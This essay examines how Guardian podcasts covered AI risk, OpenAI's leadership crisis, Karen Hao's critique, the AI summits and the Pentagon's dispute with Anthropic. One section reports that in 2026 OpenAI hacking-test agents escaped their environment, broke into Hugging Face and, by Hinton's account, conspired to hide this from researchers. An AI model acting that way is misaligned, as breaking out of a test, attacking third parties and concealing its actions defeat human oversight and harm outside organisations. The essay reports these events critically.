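Seven weeks after the Hinton episode, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risk in public, quotes the editorial as saying that "fearmongering narratives" are not constructive. The complaint is that frightening stories about the future take limited attention away from people whom AI is harming now, which could hold even if Hinton is right.

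*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, divides the objection that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into three claims: that such talk creates hype and investment, gives technology executives a dominant place in policy debates, and lets companies turn public discussion towards the future. For each claim, critics have to show that the talk caused the effect and that the effect took attention from present harms, which the paper argues is hard to do. For instance, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rush of investment, and may have caused much of the worry too. But the paper accepts that talk of the future could distract to some extent if it were very abstract, dealt only with systems that don't exist and explicitly played down current harms.

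Hinton is hard to criticise on that test, because he told *60 Minutes* that his biggest immediate worry was unemployment, and Brown notes that he had also warned about misinformation.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on how audiences respond to such warnings. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. A control group saw no headlines, while the other participants saw five, each with a short introductory text, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how large their impact would be.

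The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings compared with the control group. A dash means the paper gives no such result.

| Study | Participants | AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | Impact of immediate harm (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000, US | +0.28 | +0.18 | – |
| May 2024 | 3,000, US and Britain | – | – | −0.42 |
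| June 2024 | 4,800, US | +0.25 | +0.12 | +0.11 |

If the distraction argument were right, the last two columns should show clear falls, but only one figure does. That figure, −0.42 from May 2024, just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses (adjusted P = 0.051). The larger study a month later found no significant change. People in that study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had seen.

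The paper's title is a bit too confident for these mixed results. Hoes put it better in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. People can also worry about both at once, whereas newspapers have limited space and government departments have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly says that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, regulation and the political agenda. The objection is therefore still reasonable to raise about the AI summits, even if it is weak as a claim about what listeners think.

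In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organisations that try to influence AI policy or public opinion, which gives them an interest in which message works but also a reason to get the answer right.

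None of these studies tested *Today in Focus* or *Science Weekly*. Reading five headlines takes about a minute, whereas the Hinton episode gave listeners a long argument from a distinguished scientist. The episode could have a much stronger effect, in either direction.

### Loss of control in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when hundreds of its agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack another company. Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents, as Brangham and Norris reported for the American broadcaster PBS.

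Hinton told the Atlantic that the agents had worked together and conspired to hide what they did from the researchers. This supports part of his 2023 argument, because the agents took steps nobody had asked for in pursuit of a goal. It is weaker evidence that AI seeks power in general, since OpenAI had set these agents a hacking task. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks that headlines about machines going rogue told the wrong story and distracted from the real problem, according to PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). This repeated the earlier objection about distraction, but applied it to something that had already happened.

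Podcast directories list no episode of *Today in Focus* or *Science Weekly* about the break-ins, but this is weak evidence that neither programme made one, because the directories list almost nothing from either for July and August. They list four *Science Weekly* releases from 3 to 13 September, two about chatbots and their users and none about the break-ins.

The nearest episodes came earlier in the year. In February, *Science Weekly* looked at Moltbook, the social network for AI assistants, where bots had seemed to be plotting an uprising. The Guardian's *What bots talk about when they think humans aren’t listening* calls the excitement about it "breathless". In April the programme covered Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld because of its hacking ability, and the Guardian (2026) asks whether Anthropic's account was "the whole story". These descriptions are more sceptical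 than the treatment Hinton got in 2023. The scepticism was sensible for Moltbook, where people could have prompted the bots to say such things, but doubts about whether AI could do serious damage by hacking looked much weaker after the summer. *Today in Focus* also made an AI episode that April, but the Guardian's *Will the backlash against AI turn violent?* (2026) is about people attacking an AI company.

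Other podcasts covered the story quickly. On 22 July, the British daily podcast The News Agents released *HackGPT* (2026), a 44-minute episode that asked whether people were losing control of AI. Vox's *AI just went rogue* (2026) followed six days later. Its description says AI is "outsmarting its masters", the kind of language Khlaaf objects to. The BBC's *AI goes on a hacking spree* covered all three companies and asked how the breaches had been possible.

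The New York Times's *The Daily*, which had made its own Hinton episode with the reporter Cade Metz, returned to the risk of losing control of AI in September 2026. So did the Economist's daily podcast. Hern, who had left the Guardian and become the Economist's AI writer, considered whether a pause in AI development was possible in *The end of the world is AI?*, released on 16 September. He also discussed the Hugging Face attack in the Economist's *Anatomy of an AI attack* with Alok Jha, the magazine's science and technology editor and a former host of *Science Weekly*.

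## What did the episodes say about the companies and governments in charge of AI?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and four days later it agreed to take him back. *Today in Focus* covered the affair on 24 November in *He's back* (2023), a 30-minute episode with the Guardian journalist Blake Montgomery. In the episode description, the Guardian says staff had threatened to leave too, and asks what the affair reveals about the future of AI. The description doesn't include Montgomery's answer.

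### Sam Altman's dismissal

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company under the non-profit to raise money from investors, but the non-profit's board kept control. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity, so they could dismiss a successful chief executive without asking Microsoft, which had reportedly invested more than $13bn.

They gave almost no reason for doing so, saying only that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Tsai, 2023, *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI*). Over the weekend OpenAI went through two interim chief executives. On the Monday almost all of its 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned, according to a timeline in the business magazine Raconteur. Microsoft hired Altman and offered to match the pay of anyone who followed him (Fortune,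 2024). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had voted against Altman, publicly expressed regret.

The board could legally fire Altman, but it couldn't make the staff stay, and OpenAI was worth very little without them. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at $86bn. So the letter is good evidence that they wanted OpenAI to survive, but weaker evidence that they thought the board was wrong about Altman.

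The usual explanation that week was a dispute about safety. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in the Atlantic on deep disagreements inside OpenAI. In *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, Willison thought their article strongly supported the theory that one side wanted to sell products quickly and the other wanted to move carefully.

Later evidence points more to doubts about Altman's honesty as the reason for his dismissal. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because it had lost trust in him, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct did not require the board to remove him. Two months later, Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, said that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety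 procedures. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account of the accusations and shifting alliances by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who drew on insiders. In sworn testimony in 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a long memo for the other directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

The two explanations overlap, since a board can't supervise safety if the chief executive misleads it about safety. Still, it was too simple to conclude from the first week's coverage that cautious scientists had lost to salesmen. In June 2025 two watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published a long collection of concerns about OpenAI's leadership. Much of it had already appeared elsewhere (Fortune, 2025), so the collection added little to the case against Altman beyond making it easier to find.

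*Today in Focus* returned to OpenAI's leadership in an 11-minute evening edition, *Musk v Altman*, after Altman won a court case brought by Elon Musk. Musk had helped found OpenAI and accused Altman of betraying its non-profit purpose. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the journalist Ronan Farrow also treats that change of purpose as central to Altman's story. The trial made public ten years of emails, and the two men got on well in the earliest ones, according to the American broadcaster OPB. Musk has promised to appeal. Altman's victory has little bearing on the events of 2023, because the court judged Musk's complaint and not the board's.

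### Karen Hao and the "empire"

Hao was the guest on *Today in Focus* in May 2025, when her book *Empire of AI* came out. The account below draws mainly on the book and other interviews, not on the episode's audio.

Hao was the first journalist to profile OpenAI. When she visited in 2019, the organisation still described itself as a research laboratory working for everyone's benefit, but she found it secretive and competitive. Hao said its leaders had decided that the surest way to better AI was to train larger neural networks on more text. That took huge numbers of computer chips, which cost more than donors would give, so OpenAI needed investors, who expected products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In January 2025, Altman was at the White House to announce a plan to spend $500bn on data centres.

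OpenAI's leaders accept most of this sequence of events but say they had no choice. They argue that a non-profit funded by donations could never have built advanced AI, and that Musk himself agreed in 2017 that it needed a profit-making arm.

Hao's main example of exploited labour comes from Kenya. OpenAI outsourced work there to people earning barely more than the minimum wage, who read and sorted thousands of graphic descriptions, according to the South African news site Daily Maverick (2025). OpenAI used their labels to train a filter that keeps such material out of ChatGPT. Time magazine had reported in 2023 that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contract paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. OpenAI replied that the filtering was necessary to make its products safe and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. The filtering was necessary,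 and Hao doesn't deny it, but pointing to Sama's responsibility is a poor defence because OpenAI could have written better conditions into the contract. In late 2026 Sama went into liquidation and blamed lawsuits, according to a Time headline listed by the podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech in *When The Chips Are Down*.

Her other main subject is energy and water. She told the Oman Observer, in *Karen explores AI’s role in modern imperialism*, that companies were building data centres of 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts, or about one and a half to two and a half times the demand of San Francisco. She also said OpenAI had drafted plans for 5,000 megawatts, the average demand of New York City. The San Francisco comparisons are slightly inconsistent, since twice the power should mean twice the multiple, but the scale is right. That November, Altman spoke of OpenAI commitments for about 30,000 megawatts, far more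 than the plans she described.

Hao was much less reliable on water. Democracy Now!, an American news programme, highlighted her reporting on attempts to take massive amounts of fresh water from communities in Chile. In the book she wrote that a data centre Google planned near Santiago would use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 or so residents. The writer Andy Masley showed in late 2025 that this was far too high, and Hao accepted that there was an error, which came from a mix-up between litres and cubic metres. The corrected figures show that the data centre would have used less water than the residents. That could still be a serious burden in a drought, but it is an ordinary local planning dispute and a poor example of plunder.

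Hao told Tech Policy Press that her comparison of AI companies to empires goes back to reporting she did from 2019, when she kept meeting companies with what she saw as a colonial mindset. She argues that AI companies, like empires, claim resources that belong to other people, in this case writing, pictures and personal data. On The Intercept (2026) she said both build up economic power by exploiting labour. She adds that the companies employ or fund so many AI researchers that they influence what the public learns about the technology. She also says each company claims to be the good empire that must win before a bad one does.

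The last point describes the industry well. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over its direction, and American companies now warn about China. But empires conquered people and ruled them by force. Kenyans offered work at Sama might have had no good alternative, but no soldier made them take it. Hao acknowledges in the book that AI companies don't use the open violence of past empires. Critics have said much of the rest about mining and clothing companies for decades, and the word "empire" makes the criticism angrier more than it helps explain the industry.

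Reviewers mostly liked the book. Science News, in *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?*, called it a "jaw-dropping indictment", and the publisher, Penguin (2025), quotes praise from the Guardian's Emine Saner. OpenAI and Altman had declined to take part in the book. Altman wrote that they had cooperated with only two books, one by Hagey and one by Ashlee Vance. Earlier in the month of the *Today in Focus* episode, OpenAI announced that its non-profit would keep control of the business after a planned restructuring. This was its answer to the charge that it had abandoned its founding purpose. The events of 2023 give reason to doubt how effective that control would be in a crisis.

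Hao wants the public to push back. In interviews such as Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), she blamed the harm on the way AI is now built, not on the technology itself. She favours smaller systems built for one task, and her book ends with a Māori radio station that made speech recognition for its own language with the community's consent. She also says people can contest companies' access to the data, workers, land, power and water they need. According to a machine-written summary of the Guardian's *The OpenAI empire*, she told Americans not to wait for policymakers and suggested that people "poison" the data that companies collect. The summary misspells her name, so its wording may also be wrong, but the advice is consistent with what she has said elsewhere.

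Some of this could work. Towns can refuse data centres, and several have. Poisoning, which means altering pictures or text to mislead a model in training, is less promising because companies can filter what they collect. Her preference for small systems also has a drawback that is harder to overlook now than in 2025, because OpenAI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a large general model.

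### The AI summits

If citizens and company boards struggle to control AI companies, governments might do better. The accounts below of *Science Weekly*'s three summit episodes rely on the Guardian's descriptions of them.

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A week earlier, at a Chatham House event in London, Olivia O'Sullivan listed the risks up for discussion, including new bioweapons and highly effective disinformation. But on the summit's second day, Ian Sample joined Madeleine Finlay on *Science Weekly* "to look on the bright side", as the Guardian puts it, and Mihaela van der Schaar predicted how AI would change patient care.

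At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Britain announced an institute to test advanced models, and several leading companies agreed to let governments test theirs. The episode can't have been much help in understanding any of that. Its focus on AI's benefits, which were real, was a reasonable choice for a science programme in a week when other journalists were covering the dangers, but a listener who heard nothing else would have wondered why anyone had called a safety summit. Those who wanted the politics could turn to Brookings' *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023), which records an event in Washington on 13 November where Michelle Donelan, the British minister responsible, discussed the summit.

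The second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, was one of three subjects in the Guardian's *Election risks, safety summits and Scarlett Johansson* (2024), in which Alex Hern discussed the week's news with Finlay about a week after the summit. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, had promised to publish how they would measure severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep those risks below limits they would set themselves. Nobody at Seoul gained the power to stop a company that broke its promise. Governments agreed to link their safety institutes in a network that might share information about models and monitor incidents, according to the newsletter Transformer.

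Listeners probably learned more about OpenAI from the Scarlett Johansson story, which Transformer called the "talk of the town", than from the summit. Johansson, who had voiced an AI in the film *Her*, revealed that OpenAI had twice asked her to voice its new model, GPT-4o, and that she had declined. One of ChatGPT's voices, Sky, sounded to many people like her. (The Guardian's description calls Sky a new chatbot, but it was a voice that had been available since the previous September.) OpenAI withdrew Sky and said the voice belonged to another actress, whom it had hired before approaching Johansson. Documents seen by the Washington Post supported that. But Altman had posted the single word "her" on the day of the launch, which made the denial hard to believe, and his own board had called him less than candid six months earlier.

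The third subject was elections. The British government had called one on 22 May, and the Alan Turing Institute had just published a report on how AI might influence it. The researchers had found signs of AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, and no clear evidence that it had changed a result. After the British vote in July, they counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes, and again saw no sign that these had affected the outcome. The findings partly ease the fear that Michael Wooldridge had put first in 2023. But counts of viral fakes don't show whether people have stopped believing genuine recordings, which is hard to measure, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

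*Science Weekly* timed its coverage better for the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. In the Guardian's *DeepSeek, weapons and climate?* (2025), released a few days beforehand, Dan Milmo told Finlay what he expected to top the agenda. The episode description mentions fears of an AI arms race, energy use, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just alarmed investors with a model that rivalled American ones at a much lower reported cost. Young people from a children's AI summit also shared their hopes and fears.

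Around 60 countries, including China, signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the meeting that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. Hearing about the rivalry with China and the concern over energy would have prepared listeners well for both the statement and the American refusal. Catastrophic risk, the main subject at Bletchley, had largely gone from the agenda, and it isn't in the episode description either.

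Neither programme seems to have made an episode about the fourth summit, held in New Delhi, India, in February 2026. Episode lists for *Today in Focus* from 10 to 24 February and for *Science Weekly* from 10 February to 5 March (Guardian, 2026) include nothing on it, though a host could have mentioned it in passing. Finlay was on *Today in Focus* the day the summit opened, discussing whether Barack Obama believes in aliens. *Science Weekly* covered magnesium supplements that week, then psychedelics and chins.

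The New Delhi summit was an odd one for the podcasts to miss, because it was the closest of the four summits to Hao's argument about who owns AI's resources. Before it began, she told the AI Now Institute that calling poorer countries "data rich" encourages companies to extract their data, much as colonial powers extracted raw materials. At the summit, more than 30 countries worked on how poorer nations could get access to computing power, data and models, as Carnegie India reports. *Today in Focus*, where Hao had been a guest, did not cover that work. In *Live from New Delhi*, Allen and McCullough also discuss the investments that companies announced at the summit. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes a shift over the four summits from existential risk to economic opportunity, and asks whether that is progress or a loss of focus.

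Companies and governments have since agreed that AI could threaten encryption. On 3 December 2026, the Guardian's evening edition covered a warning that AI breakthroughs could put the encryption protecting passwords, bank accounts and national intelligence at risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a coalition urging organisations to upgrade as soon as possible. When Anthropic alone warned about Mythos in April, *Science Weekly* could reasonably ask whether the warning was publicity. Publicity is a less convincing explanation for the encryption warning, because the US National Security Agency had issued its own alert.

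### AI in war

On 3 March 2026, *Science Weekly* asked "Does Trump want to wage an AI-powered war?" According to the episode description, the White House had reportedly used AI twice in three months "to effect regime change", first in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and then to help plan the strikes that killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Chris Stokel-Walker told Finlay why he saw, in the Guardian's words, "a dangerous turning point".

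The phrase "regime change" credits the software with a lot, given that special forces captured Maduro and his own vice-president took over. A language model can help in a war by reading intelligence reports quickly, suggesting targets and comparing plans, but the public reports don't show how much difference it made in either operation. The Pentagon had already been using AI to analyse drone footage for years.

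The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was newer. Anthropic would not let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until the end of the week to allow unrestricted use, as Brookings recounts. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. A day later, the military reportedly used Claude in the attack on Iran. WBUR (2026), a Boston radio station, asked whether the company was a threat.

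The label looks more like a punishment for refusing than a response to fear of sabotage, because a department with that fear would not have relied on Claude in its biggest Middle Eastern operation since the Iraq war. Using Claude for another day proves little by itself, though, since the military could hardly have replaced it overnight. In its episode description, the Guardian attributes the split to concerns that Claude was being used in ways Anthropic had prohibited, but doesn't mention the ultimatum, which is the most revealing part of the story.

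The Pentagon's case deserves more consideration than the episode's title suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is unelected, so it is strange for him to decide what an elected government's armed forces may do within the law. Anthropic replied that today's models are too unreliable to choose whom to kill, and that the law had not kept up with the surveillance AI makes possible. A company can normally refuse to sell something it thinks unsafe, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. It immediately signed a contract with OpenAI. Altman said that this contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, which makes it harder to see why the Pentagon found Anthropic's limits intolerable.

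Chatham House's podcast *AI wars* (2026) discussed the dispute alongside China's push to use AI throughout its economy and military. That context helps explain the Pentagon's impatience, since American officials don't expect Chinese companies to refuse their government anything.

Six days after the *Science Weekly* episode, Anthropic sued the government in California and Washington, according to *Rational Security* (Anderson, Roberts and colleagues, 2026). PBS reported that one judge ordered the administration to remove the label, but that an appeals court ruled against the company in April in a further round of the dispute.
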